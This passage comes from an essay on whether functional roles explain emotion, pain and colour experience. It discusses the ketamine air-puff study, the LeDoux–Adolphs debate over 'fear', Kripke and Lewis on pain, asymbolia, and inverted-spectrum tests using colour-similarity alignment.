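Mice cannot say how they feel, and researchers can rarely put electrodes inside a human brain. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025) compared the two species by blowing annoying but harmless puffs of air at the eye, as opticians do to test for glaucoma.

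Four healthy volunteers who had taken ketamine before each received a low dose of it on one visit and salt water on another, without being told which was which. They had forty puffs on each visit. With salt water, they blinked at once and then kept their eyes partly closed for longer, and they described the puffs as unpleasant. With ketamine, they still blinked and were still aware of the puffs, but the longer closure decreased and they largely stopped finding the puffs unpleasant. The volunteers whose eye closure changed most also reported the greatest change in experience, though four people are too few to establish a correlation.

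The researchers then worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to monitor their seizures. Each puff produced a fast signal across much of the brain, followed by slower activity that lasted longer in some areas. Ketamine reduced the slow activity and left the fast signal largely intact. Neither an ordinary blink nor the sound of a puff aimed elsewhere produced the same pattern.

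Sixteen patients received the puffs, but Kauvar and colleagues analysed the brain recordings of only seven. They excluded two because their doses were not comparable. They chose the seven from the other fourteen because ketamine had clearly reduced their late eye closure and the closure had then recovered. This is a sensible way to find out what happens in the brain when the response disappears, but it cannot show how reliably ketamine has that effect. It also left out patients who took ketamine and went on squinting, who would have been a useful comparison. If the slow activity belongs to the emotional response, it should have survived in those patients, so a reduction would have pointed to an effect of the drug instead.

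Mice received puffs in series of eight, three seconds apart. Their eyes closed further with each puff and stayed partly closed for about 15 seconds after the last one. In a separate test, six mice licked less for a sweet drink during and after the puffs. Ketamine again left the blink intact but greatly reduced the longer closure.

Kauvar and colleagues explain the build-up with a simple model, in which each puff pushes the state towards a maximum and the state decays between puffs. Suppose, for illustration, that a puff closes 20 per cent of the gap between the present level and a maximum of 1, and that the state then decays for 2.75 seconds before the next puff:

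| | Time constant of 10 seconds | Time constant of 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Level just after the first puff | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Level just after the eighth puff | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Level ten seconds after the eighth puff | 0.18 | almost 0 |

The first puff has the same effect in both cases, but the state accumulates only if it decays slowly. Kauvar and colleagues could fit the mouse data from before and during ketamine by changing only the time constant for decay. On their account, the puff still registers under ketamine, but its effects fade too quickly to build into an emotional response.

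### What the human reports added

Several researchers doubt that the lasting state is an emotion. In Central Florida Public Media's *To get from experience to emotion, the brain hits 'sustain'* (2025), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett says that sustained signals also occur when people concentrate or remember, and that ketamine interferes with those states too. Kauvar and colleagues' own study supports her, because ketamine also shortened the lasting brain response of mice to an emotionally neutral tone, although this response was briefer than the one to the puffs.

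A patient's description of the drug also fits Barrett's objection. The Transmitter's *Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people* (2025) quotes a participant who knew the puffs were happening but added, "I wasn't really there paying attention to it." That could equally describe a loss of emotion or a loss of attention. Diazepam, an anxiety drug, did not separate the blink from the longer closure in mice. This may mean only that annoyance differs from anxiety, but it is another reason not to treat the longer closure as a measure of negative emotion in general.

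Karl Deisseroth, who led the research, answers by appealing to people's reports of their feelings. He says the response was emotional because "that's how it was described by the humans experiencing it". The Transmitter also quotes Adolphs, who is unconvinced and wants more experiments on how the response functions. He would like to know whether unpleasant pictures, sounds or smells produce the same brain activity, and whether a signal that predicts a puff can produce it without the puff. These experiments would test whether the response generalises, and they could be done on animals because they don't require verbal reports.

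Kauvar and colleagues used Anderson and Adolphs's features to identify an emotion state in mice without human reports. The mice's eye closure persisted, grew over a series of puffs to the eye and came with a change in an unrelated behaviour, and animals generally try to avoid such puffs. The evidence on scaling is mixed, however, because the late closure, measured relative to the blink, increased with the number of puffs but not with their pressure. More tests on mice could settle whether the state has these features.

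The human reports did help with a different question, whether the squint was more than a way to protect the eye. They linked it to displeasure. They also showed that people on ketamine were still aware of the puffs, which researchers could not have learned from the squint alone. In their supplementary material, Kauvar and colleagues accept that subjective experience is "less clear in mice" and do not claim that a mouse's experience is the same as a person's. Concluding that the mice disliked the puffs as the patients did requires assuming that similar behaviour and brain activity go with similar feelings. *Bridging the Gap* says that researchers who make such inferences should support them with clear arguments and evidence. The study provides some evidence that the two species are similar, but researchers could check that evidence against reports only in the humans.

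### Keeping "fear" for the feeling

LeDoux rejects the inference to mouse feelings. He told The Transmitter that nothing could show that a mouse has an emotional state comparable to a human's. He became known for tracing the circuits through which rats learn to freeze at a sound that predicts an electric shock. Researchers called this "fear conditioning", and LeDoux now thinks the name misled people. Scientists have found that the amygdala helps control freezing, but anyone who reads that it is the brain's fear centre will suppose they have found the source of the feeling.

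He therefore proposes to use "fear" only for the conscious feeling and to describe the rest in terms of threat conditioning and defensive circuits. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* describes other ways of marking the difference. Some researchers write "fear-like", and Kent Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means a process that may not involve a feeling. Jaak Panksepp wrote the names of basic emotions in capitals, as in RAGE, though he believed many animals consciously experience these emotions.

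Adolphs and LeDoux disagree partly about words. Both distinguish the state that organises defence from the feeling of fear, and both want scientists to say which of them an experiment measured. Adolphs uses "fear" for the defensive state, while LeDoux uses it for the feeling. LeDoux's usage helps patients and newspaper readers understand the word as scientists mean it. Adolphs's usage makes it easier to describe what a frightened person and a fleeing animal have in common.

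In 2016, LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine proposed that two brain systems respond to threats. One, largely below the cortex, controls defensive behaviour and bodily changes such as a racing heart. The other, mainly in the cortex, produces the feeling of fear. The first can influence the second but can also work without it, as when people's bodies react to threatening pictures they do not consciously see.

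LeDoux's own account of the feeling of fear is functional. With the philosopher Richard Brown, he has suggested that people feel fear when the brain forms a higher-level representation of themselves as being in danger. He objects that researchers studied one function, the control of defence, and assumed they were explaining another.

### Did anxiety research aim at the wrong target?

If LeDoux is right, the confusion may have harmed patients. Drug companies have long tested possible anxiety treatments by measuring whether rodents freeze less or explore more. On the two-system view, a drug that passes these tests might make people less timid without making them feel less anxious.

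Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, including LeDoux, developed this argument in a 2022 review. They wrote that treatments based on behaviour and bodily responses have mostly been disappointing, and that these responses correlate less closely with patients' feelings than researchers usually assume. They concluded that psychiatry should study subjective experience directly, with the methods scientists now use to study consciousness.

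A weak correlation is not enough to show that there are two systems. If two measures are unreliable, they will seem less closely related than the things they measure. The usual formula is:

- observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If fear and defensive responses have a true correlation of 0.8, but questionnaires measure fear with a reliability of 0.6 and skin sensors measure defensive responses with a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be only about 0.44.

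A treatment that changes one response but not the other is better evidence. In 2018, Taschereau-Dumouchel and another group of colleagues rewarded people whenever a brain scanner detected activity patterns associated with an animal they feared, without telling them what earned the reward. Afterwards, their skin and amygdala responded less to pictures of that animal, but they did not report feeling less afraid of it. LeDoux and Pine would predict this result. However, the experiment was small, the participants were not patients, and the change in their bodily responses may have been too slight to affect how they felt.

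The psychologists Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington criticised the two-system view in 2018. They argued that a single central fear state produces the feeling, the behaviour and the bodily changes, but that other influences can alter each separately, so the three need not match exactly. A frightened soldier may stand still because running would be worse, and a patient may play down fear out of embarrassment. Fanselow and Pennington worried that LeDoux's approach would reduce the study of fear to what people say about it.

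The success of some treatments also counts against the claim that behaviour was the wrong target. In exposure therapy, which grew partly out of research on animal learning, people gradually face what they fear, much as a rat hears the sound many times without a shock until it stops freezing. Many patients feel less afraid afterwards. Drugs such as diazepam make rats less cautious in standard tests and reduce the anxiety people report.

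The disappointing record of newer drugs has other possible explanations. A healthy mouse that freezes briefly may be a poor model of a person who has worried for years, even if the mouse feels fear. Drugs for other psychiatric disorders have also often failed after promising results in animals. The review makes a good case for asking patients how they feel and treating their answers as a main trial result. It does not establish that treatments failed because animal researchers studied behaviour, since nobody has compared drug programmes that differed only in that respect.

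### Whether "emotion" is one thing

Adolphs and LeDoux disagree about what the word "fear" should refer to, but both expect it to refer to something definite. Barrett doubts this. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain uses past experience and learned concepts to make sense of signals from the body and the surroundings, and it has no dedicated circuit for fear or anger. A pounding heart might become part of fear before an operation and part of excitement before a race. One person's fear may also have little in common physically with another's.

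Adolphs and Andler accept some of Barrett's evidence. They cite reviews that found feelings such as sadness or anger hard to match with consistent patterns in the brain or body, and they agree that the present list of emotions is probably wrong. They infer that scientists have not yet found the right categories, whereas Barrett infers that emotions are too variable to have fixed ones. They also object that Barrett relies too heavily on findings about the brain. Measuring every circuit in a games console might not reveal that it was running a game, and in the same way, they argue, researchers need to know what a brain state does for an animal before they can say which emotion it is.

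Barrett's objection to the air-puff study is compatible with a functional account of the mind. She told Central Florida Public Media that the brain creates emotion the same way it creates thoughts, perceptions and actions. If so, the functions are real, but those we call "emotion" are not a distinct group. She also thinks a puff of air probably means something different to a mouse than to a person, who can give it an abstract meaning. Two states could then share all four of Anderson and Adolphs's features and still differ in important ways.

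The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa goes further and considers "emotion" itself too broad a category for science. He studies how networks across the brain combine what people usually separate into emotion and cognition. He praised Kauvar and colleagues for following activity across the whole brain over time, but doubted that a puff of air is enough to cause an emotion, because it is so unlike people's complex emotional experiences.

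Pessoa's position resembles Machery's discourse eliminativism about "concepts". The hypothalamus studies give it some support, because they explain aggression and mating in detail and would lose nothing without the word "emotion". But the word has also been useful. Researchers looked for persistence and scaling in these neurons partly because they had a general idea of what an emotion state should be like. If studies keep finding the same features together in flies, mice and people, that will be a reason to keep the category. Pessoa will have a stronger case if the features are repeatedly found separately.

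### What would count as success

Imagine a drug that makes mice less likely to freeze and lets people with a spider phobia pick up a spider. The patients' hearts no longer race, but they say they feel as terrified as before.

LeDoux would say that the drug had treated the patients' avoidance but not their fear. He would count research as successful if it explained how the brain produces the feeling of fear and led to treatments that reduced that feeling. Fanselow and Pennington would suspect that the drug had blocked some effects of the central fear state without removing the state itself. They would look for a treatment that acted earlier and changed both the behaviour and the feeling.

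Barrett would want to know how each patient's brain was still producing fear when the body was calm, and why two patients with the same diagnosis might need different help. She would not expect to find a single circuit that the drug had missed. Pessoa could be satisfied with an explanation of how activity across the brain led to the patients' actions and words, even if it didn't divide that activity into emotional and cognitive parts.

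Adolphs and Andler would also still have to explain the patients' reports, since these are among the effects that a functional theory has to account for. They call their approach a promissory note. They say it will have succeeded if it produces a useful theory that accounts for a substantial part of the common-sense view of emotion, though some aspects may remain unexplained. They even think that a theory that initially sets feelings aside might eventually explain them. An opponent of functionalism will reply that even a complete theory of emotion states would leave out the feeling of terror.

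## Whether the roles of pain and colour settle how they feel

Opponents of functionalism have usually argued from pain and the sight of a colour, which are simpler experiences than terror. Pain obviously protects the body, and functionalists say that hurting is part of how it does so. But it seems that the look of green could have served every purpose of the look of red equally well.

### What counts as pain

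Medical researchers distinguish pain from nociception, the process by which the nervous system detects and signals harmful stimuli. In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its 1979 definition of pain to "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. In its notes to the definition, the IASP warns that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to show that someone is in pain. It also asks clinicians to respect a person's report of pain, and adds that people and animals who cannot communicate may still feel it. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* points out that the older definition relied on a person's ability to describe the experience.

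Cohen, Weisman and Quintner (2026), in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object to the word "resembling" in that definition. Suppose a patient says it feels as if there were a knife in her back, and a clinician finds no damage. Under the definition, her experience counts as pain because it resembles one that damage causes, and the clinician could never have grounds to deny this. Cohen and colleagues would define pain as an unpleasant experience associated with nociception and let the clinician judge whether nociception is present. They include the immune system's role in nociception, and they cite a review that found no convincing case of pain without nociception.

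This proposal differs from functionalism, though it may sound similar because it makes a certain kind of cause part of what pain is. Lewis defined an experience by its *typical* causes and effects, so a particular pain can have an unusual cause, and a functionalist has no reason to deny that the patient is in pain.

### Kripke on heat and pain

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) considered the identity theorists' claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres, which they compared to the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules. He argued that if such an identity is true, it could not have been false. If heat is molecular motion, no possible situation contains one without the other. Yet people seem able to imagine molecules moving without heat. Kripke thought they are really imagining a situation where heat is present but nobody feels it as warmth, perhaps because the creatures there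 have different nerves.

That explanation does not work for pain. Someone who imagines C-fibres firing without any feeling of pain cannot be imagining a pain that doesn't feel like pain, because a state is pain if and only if it feels like pain. Kripke concluded that C-fibres really could fire without pain, so the two are not identical. The same reasoning threatens functionalism, since people also seem able to imagine zombies, which function as we do but feel nothing. Levine, in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), drew only the weaker conclusion that there is an explanatory gap. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* disputes Kripke's contrast between pain and heat, but acknowledges that this is not a direct argument for the identity theory.

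Lewis thought that Kripke had misunderstood the word "pain", which he took to work like "the winner of the race", a phrase that applies to whoever came first and could have applied to someone else. On this view, C-fibre firing is pain if it plays the role of pain in human beings, but it would not have been pain if it had played some other role. Lewis could therefore agree that C-fibres might have fired without pain and still identify pain with C-fibre firing in actual people. His view implies, however, that the very state a person is now suffering from could have existed without being a pain, which Kripke found absurd.

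### The madman and the Martian

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis described two creatures that a theory of pain should allow for. The madman feels pain just as other people do, but moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to be rid of it. The Martian reacts to injury as people do, groaning and trying to make the pain stop, but has no neurons. When someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid.

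The identity theory counts the madman as being in pain, because he has the human brain state, but excludes the Martian. A simple functionalism does the reverse. Lewis included both by defining pain relative to a population. A creature is in pain if it is in the state that typically plays the role of pain among creatures of its kind. The madman and the Martian both qualify, because each is in the state that makes most of his kind groan.

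On this definition, whether the madman hurts depends partly on other people. Suppose a disaster killed everyone except those whose pain worked like his. If the survivors then counted as the relevant population, his state would no longer be pain, although nothing in him had changed. Lewis used several criteria for choosing the population, including membership of a natural species, and these might prevent that result. But they seem irrelevant to how the madman feels.

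A functionalist could deny that the madman is in pain. Lewis stipulated that he feels what others feel, but perhaps nobody could feel that and not mind it at all. In a postscript, Lewis answered a "friend of qualia", who insists that people in pain are aware of something they can recognise when it returns. Lewis agreed, but said this is part of pain's role, because pain causes people to judge that they are in pain and enables them to recognise it later. If so, the madman's state plays some of that role. Neurologists have met people whose condition is a little like his.

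### Pain that people do not mind

People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, can tell that a pinprick is painful but do not seem to care, and some smile or laugh during the test. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, all with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals about the state of the body. The patients could tell sharp from dull but didn't pull away and showed little or no distress.

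The opposite also happens. In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues aimed a laser at the left hand of a man whose stroke had damaged the cortex that handles touch on the left side of his body. He could not say what the sensation was like, or where between his fingertips and shoulder he felt it, but he found it clearly unpleasant and wanted to avoid it.

Many philosophers conclude that pain has a sensory part and an affective part, its unpleasantness, and that people with asymbolia have lost only the unpleasantness. The philosopher Colin Klein disagrees. Some of Berthier's patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, which cause no pain, so Klein suggests that they had stopped caring about their bodies in general. Their pain might then be unchanged, much as an order stays the same when a soldier stops caring about the person who gave it.

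Patients who take morphine sometimes say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. In 1979, however, Richard Gracely and colleagues stimulated the nerves in volunteers' teeth and found that another opioid, fentanyl, reduced the intensity of the pain but not its unpleasantness. The patients' remark is therefore good evidence that some people on opioids distinguish intensity from unpleasantness, but poor evidence that opioids act only on unpleasantness.

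The unpleasantness of pain also does not seem to depend on a single brain area. In 2016 Justin Feinstein and colleagues tested a man who had lost most of his insula, amygdala and anterior cingulate cortex, three regions that researchers had linked to the suffering in pain. He still found pain unpleasant, at times excessively so.

### Silencing neurons in the amygdala

Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, looked for neurons involved in that unpleasantness in mice. They used miniature head-mounted microscopes to watch neurons in the basolateral amygdala while applying heat, cold and pinpricks to a paw. About 24 per cent of the active neurons responded to at least one of these. Some also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste or a loud noise, but about 6 per cent of all the neurons responded only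 to painful stimuli.

The researchers then engineered mice so that a drug would silence the neurons that had been active during pinpricks. With those neurons silent, the mice still withdrew a paw from a pinprick, but they paid less attention to the paw afterwards and tried to escape less often. On a track with painfully hot and cold ends, untreated mice soon learned to avoid the ends, while treated mice visited them more often and stayed longer. The treatment did not make the mice bolder in a test of anxiety or reduce their liking for sugar water.

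In another experiment, the researchers injured a nerve in mice, which made the mice unusually averse to cold. When the researchers silenced neurons that had come to respond to light touch, the mice showed almost no preference between a cold floor and a neutral one, though their paws remained oversensitive.

Corder and colleagues conclude that they reduced the unpleasantness of pain in mice without altering its sensory part. Their evidence that the sensory part was unchanged is weaker, because they tested detection mainly by whether a mouse withdrew its paw, which can be a spinal reflex. The mice may still have felt pain but no longer been troubled by it, as some patients on morphine report, or they may have lost more of the sensation than this test could detect.

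Corder and colleagues cite people who, after damage to the amygdala, could detect harmful stimuli but did not find them unpleasant. One was H.M., whose operation removed much of his amygdala as well as his hippocampus. In a 1985 study, he did not call any heat painful, however intense. But he also reported little change in his hunger after a meal, so he may have had a wider difficulty in judging or describing his bodily states.

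Later work has found similar divisions elsewhere in the brain. *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions* (2026) reports that in a mouse model of trigeminal neuralgia, a severe facial pain, one group of neurons in the thalamus handles nociception and another, which becomes active later, drives anxiety. A pain researcher quoted in The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025) describes a similar delay in ordinary pain, in which the brain works out where a pinprick is and what kind it is within about 300 milliseconds and evaluates it as bad some hundreds of milliseconds later. A patient who rates pain from 1 to 10 has to combine all of this in one number.

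### Finer roles or something left over

These cases refute versions of functionalism that give pain a single role, but a functionalist can give separate roles to locating an injury, finding it unpleasant and wanting to get away. In the human cases, a change in how the pain felt came with a change in what the person did or said, as functionalism predicts. This is only modest support, because clinicians learn how a pain feels from what the person does and says, so they could not have discovered a change in feeling that left every reaction the same.

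People with asymbolia still recognise something as pain, and an opponent of functionalism can ask what they recognise, since it cannot be the usual distress. A functionalist will answer that they recognise a state that still carries information about the place, strength and kind of stimulus. This explains why they use the word "pain", but not why the sensation feels like anything at all. That is the general objection to functionalism, and cases of asymbolia do not strengthen it.

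The cases complicate Kripke's argument, which treats feeling like pain as a single property that a state either has or lacks. A patient who says "it is painful, but I don't mind" is in a state that feels like pain in one way but not in another. Kripke could restate the argument about unpleasantness alone without weakening it, because any state that feels unpleasant to someone is unpleasant.

Some functionalists accept that they must explain how pain feels. Thorat and Chopra say that a complete theory must account for, among other things, how an episode of pain hurts and how the hurting relates to avoidance, learning and detecting harm.

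### Should scientists drop "pain"?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the common-sense idea of pain has two conflicting strands. People speak of a pain in the thumb as if it were a condition of the thumb, but they also treat pain as an experience, which exists only while someone feels it. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle asked how pain could be both an experience and the thing experienced.

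Dennett argued in 1978 that the everyday concept of pain is incoherent, so nothing could satisfy it. People assume that pain is always awful and that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. If morphine patients sincerely report pain that they don't mind, one of those assumptions must be false. A less drastic response than Dennett's is to give up one assumption and keep the concept, as physicists did with heat.

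In *The Myth of Pain* (1999), Hardcastle relied more on neuroscience. She distinguished the system that signals damage from another that suppresses those signals, and argued that the everyday picture of pain as one simple feeling misleads doctors and patients. Jennifer Corns developed the view further in *The Complex Reality of Pain* (2020). She argues that each pain results from its own mixture of many mechanisms, so scientists can say little that is true of all pains and only pains, and should study narrower categories instead. Corns thinks pains are real and that everyone else should keep talking about them, which makes her a discourse eliminativist about pain and not an entity eliminativist.

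The way doctors treat pain partly supports Corns. Drugs such as ibuprofen help with a sprained ankle but do little for pain from a damaged nerve, for which doctors often prescribe drugs first developed for epilepsy or depression. Researchers need narrower terms than "pain" to explain how these drugs work, but to find out whether they work, they have to ask patients with very different conditions how much it hurts. The variety of mechanisms is therefore a reason not to use "pain" as an explanation, but the word can still name what needs explaining.

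### Measuring pain in the brain

Brain scans can help detect pain, which might seem to make it unnecessary to ask whether pain's role settles how it feels. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues analysed scans of 114 people and found a pattern of activity, the neurologic pain signature, that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth. It correctly identified about 94 per cent of painful conditions (its sensitivity) and about 94 per cent of painless ones (its specificity). The signature weakened when volunteers received an opioid. It was less good at distinguishing heat pain from the distress of seeing a photograph of a former partner, with a specificity of 73 per cent.

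Even 94 per cent would not justify overruling what people say. Suppose that 100 people report pain, 10 of them are lying, and the test works as well on them as it did in the laboratory:

- honest people whom the test wrongly marks as free of pain = 6% of 90 ≈ 5
- liars whom the test correctly marks as free of pain = 94% of 10 ≈ 9

More than a third of the people whom the test contradicts would really be in pain.

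The signature tracks changes in one person's pain ratings well but is much worse at predicting which people will report more pain than others. Xiaochun Han and colleagues found this in 2022 when they examined data from 295 people in eight studies. Either people's brains differ in how they produce pain, or people use the rating scale differently, and the scans could not show which.

Chronic pain may need its own measures. In 2023 Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues placed electrodes in the brains of four people with severe nerve pain, who rated their pain several times a day for months. The team trained a computer model to predict each person's ratings from the recordings. The predictions relied mostly on sustained activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which tended to differ from the brief activity evoked by a short burst of heat.

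In each of these studies, researchers decided which brain activity indicated pain by comparing it with people's reports. A measure based on that activity could become good enough to cast doubt on a particular report, but not on reports in general, because researchers judge its accuracy by them.

### Swapping red and green

Philosophers have long used colour to argue that two people could function alike but have different experiences. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, traces the best-known example, the inverted spectrum, to John Locke. In this example, tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both learned to call tomatoes "red" and grass "green", and both stop at red lights. If they also share every other functional state, functional states do not determine how colours look, and functionalism is false.

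The swap is much harder to imagine with pain than with colour. The person would have to feel what others feel in a warm bath whenever she burned herself, yet scream, beg for it to stop and dread its return. Unpleasantness seems closely connected to wanting relief, in a way that the look of red isn't connected to any particular desire or reaction. A functionalist account of unpleasantness is therefore more plausible than one of hue.

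Some people may really experience red and green the other way round. People see colour by comparing the responses of different kinds of cone in the retina, and genes determine which light-sensitive pigment each kind contains. Two genetic variants each cause a form of red-green colour blindness by putting the wrong pigment in one kind of cone. A man who inherited both would have the two pigments swapped, so he could tell red from green, but his signals for them might be reversed. In 1996 the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin discussed an estimate that this affects about 14 men in 10,000. But no one has confirmed a case, and such a man's brain might have developed normally by learning which signals go with which colours.

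C. L. Hardin and other philosophers replied that most swaps would show, because colours are not arranged symmetrically. Suppose people rate how similar two colours look on a scale from 1 to 10. The swapped viewer sees red things as others see green things, and the reverse. These invented ratings compare what she would say in two different colour spaces:

| Colours compared | Symmetric space: ordinary viewer | Symmetric space: swapped viewer | Asymmetric space: ordinary viewer | Asymmetric space: swapped viewer |
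|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Green and yellow | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Green and blue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Red and green | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow and blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the symmetric space, the swapped viewer gives the same ratings as everyone else. Her ratings differ in the asymmetric space because she rates yellow as closer to red than to green. Four colours can be arranged in 24 ways, including the original. Eight of these arrangements leave the ratings unchanged in the symmetric space, but only the original does in the asymmetric one.

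Human colour experience is asymmetric in several ways. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and darkened yellow turns into brown or olive while darkened blue still looks blue. These asymmetries make it unlikely that many people see inverted colours without anyone noticing. They do not alone defeat the inverted-spectrum argument against functionalism, which requires only that some creature could have a symmetric colour space. One could also imagine someone whose colours are all unfamiliar to other people but stand in the same relations to one another as ordinary colours do.

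### Matching colours without labels

*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) studied colour similarity without assuming that a red patch gives everyone the same experience. Earlier studies usually made that assumption and compared people's ratings patch by patch. The researchers showed pairs drawn from 93 colours to 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness, mostly red-green, and asked how different the two colours looked. Nobody could rate all 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers combined the answers of groups of 128 people. For each group they made a map in which colours that looked alike lay close together.

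A computer then tried to fit one group's map to another's with the colour names removed. It looked for the matching that made this sum as small as possible:

- mismatch = sum of (*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D′*(*k*, *l*))² × *Γ*(*i*, *k*) × *Γ*(*j*, *l*)

Here *D*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between colours *i* and *j* on the first map, *D′*(*k*, *l*) is the distance between colours *k* and *l* on the second, and *Γ*(*i*, *k*) is how strongly the computer matches colour *i* with colour *k*. The sum is small when pairs of colours on one map are matched with pairs about the same distance apart on the other. Only one matching makes the sum zero with the asymmetric ratings above, but eight do with the symmetric ratings, so the computer could not distinguish red from green.

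The researchers restored the names afterwards to see how often the computer had matched a colour with itself. These are the averages over 20 random pairs of groups:

| Groups compared | Same colour was the best match | Same colour was among the five best |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

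Groups of the same size matched well within each kind of vision, so noise alone does not explain the failure in the third row. The typical and colour-blind maps were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.66 between their distances in one comparison. But reds and greens lay close together on the colour-blind map and far apart on the typical one, which was probably enough to prevent a match. Kawakita and colleagues suggest that people whose maps cannot match must have different experiences, though they do not claim that a match shows the experiences are the same.

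The results apply to groups, and an average can hide a few unusual people. Each participant rated at most 162 pairs, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each. The University of Tokyo reports that the team plans to make that comparison.

### What the ratings measure

People's ratings may also draw on what they know about colours. In 1992 Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people to compare colours from their names alone. People with red-green colour blindness gave much the same answers as people with typical vision, but different answers when they saw the colours. The mismatch that Kawakita and colleagues found therefore suggests that their colour-blind participants were mainly judging what they saw. This is less certain for the participants with typical vision, because they would give similar answers whether they judged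 by sight or from what they know about colour names.

Young children know less about colour words than adults do. In a study described in Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues asked children and adults to compare colours. Both groups' comparisons had similar structures, with some gradual changes as children grew older. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything about qualia?* (2025), Bosten and Franklin showed that careless answers could explain the changes. They took adults' ratings, replaced some with random ones, from 20 per cent for a three-year-old to 5 per cent for a twelve-year-old, and added further noise. The simulated ratings showed the same trends as the children's real ones.

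A simple case shows why. Suppose that everyone sees red and blue as very different and means to give the lowest rating on a scale from 1 to 4. A random answer averages 2.5:

- average rating at age three = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3
- average rating at age twelve = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2.5 ≈ 1.08

Red and blue would seem to grow less alike with age, although nothing about how they looked had changed.

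Bosten and Franklin also doubt that such tasks measure qualia at all. Models of basic colour signals account well for adults' ratings, and a change at any stage from the cones to the cortex could alter those ratings. This is a good reason not to treat similarity ratings as a direct measure of experience. It is less of a problem for a functionalist, who expects how colours look to depend on how the visual system distinguishes them.

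### What a match leaves open

People's brains also respond to colour in similar ways. Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels scanned 15 people while they looked at shades of red, green and yellow. According to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*, they trained a computer on some people's brain responses to colour, then used it to work out which colours other people were seeing. Bartels told Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* that the findings cannot show how it feels to see red. Someone who thinks experience is a brain process could still count them as evidence that people's experiences are alike, but no brain scan could be evidence against an inversion with no physical basis.

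People with similar brains can still see the same thing differently. In 2015 some people saw a dress in a photograph as blue and black, and others saw it as white and gold. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Do we see the same colors as others?*, Bartels explains that the brain has to estimate the lighting to see a colour, and that people's brains sometimes do this differently. The difference was obvious because it affected how people described the dress, and scientists can study such differences in the ordinary way. The inverted spectrum is puzzling only because it is supposed to affect nothing.

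Some researchers make the bolder claim that the look of a colour consists entirely in its relations to other experiences. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) describes a structural approach that defines the redness of red by relations such as being more like orange than like blue. If that is right, two people whose colours stand in all the same relations must see the same colours. Allen objects that one person's red could differ from another's if all their other colours also differed in a way that kept the relations the same.

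The symmetric colour space gives a further reason for doubt, because red and green have the same relations in it. Each scores 5 with yellow, 5 with blue and 1 with the other. Nobody could tell which was which from a definition by similarity alone, though a person looking at both would immediately see a difference. Defenders can reply that human colours are not symmetric, or they can add more relations, such as those between colours and emotions or sounds. Adding relations makes an undetectable swap harder to find, but it doesn't prove that the experience consists in those relations.

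*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports that GPT-4's colour similarities also matched those of people with typical vision. Neither GPT-4 nor the typical viewers matched the colour-blind group. Kawakita and colleagues do not conclude that language models see red, and a functionalist need not either, because similarity ratings are only a small part of what seeing red enables a person to do.

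Matching methods may be more informative about taste and smell. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) points out that people find the structure of these experiences hard to introspect and that researchers know much less about how the qualities relate to one another. A mismatch between two people's maps of smell would be a discovery about how their experiences differ. If the maps matched, a functionalist would count that as evidence that the smells were alike, but someone who believes in undetectable inversions would have expected the same result.

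## Whether conscious seeing is more than available information

People sometimes look straight at something and don't see it, so a theory of conscious vision has to explain what makes the difference, as well as why red looks the way it does. The most ambitious functional answer is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and Dehaene and others developed into a theory of the brain. On this theory, being conscious of something consists entirely in the brain making information about it available to many of its systems at once, so phenomenal consciousness would be the same thing as access consciousness.

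### Fame in the brain

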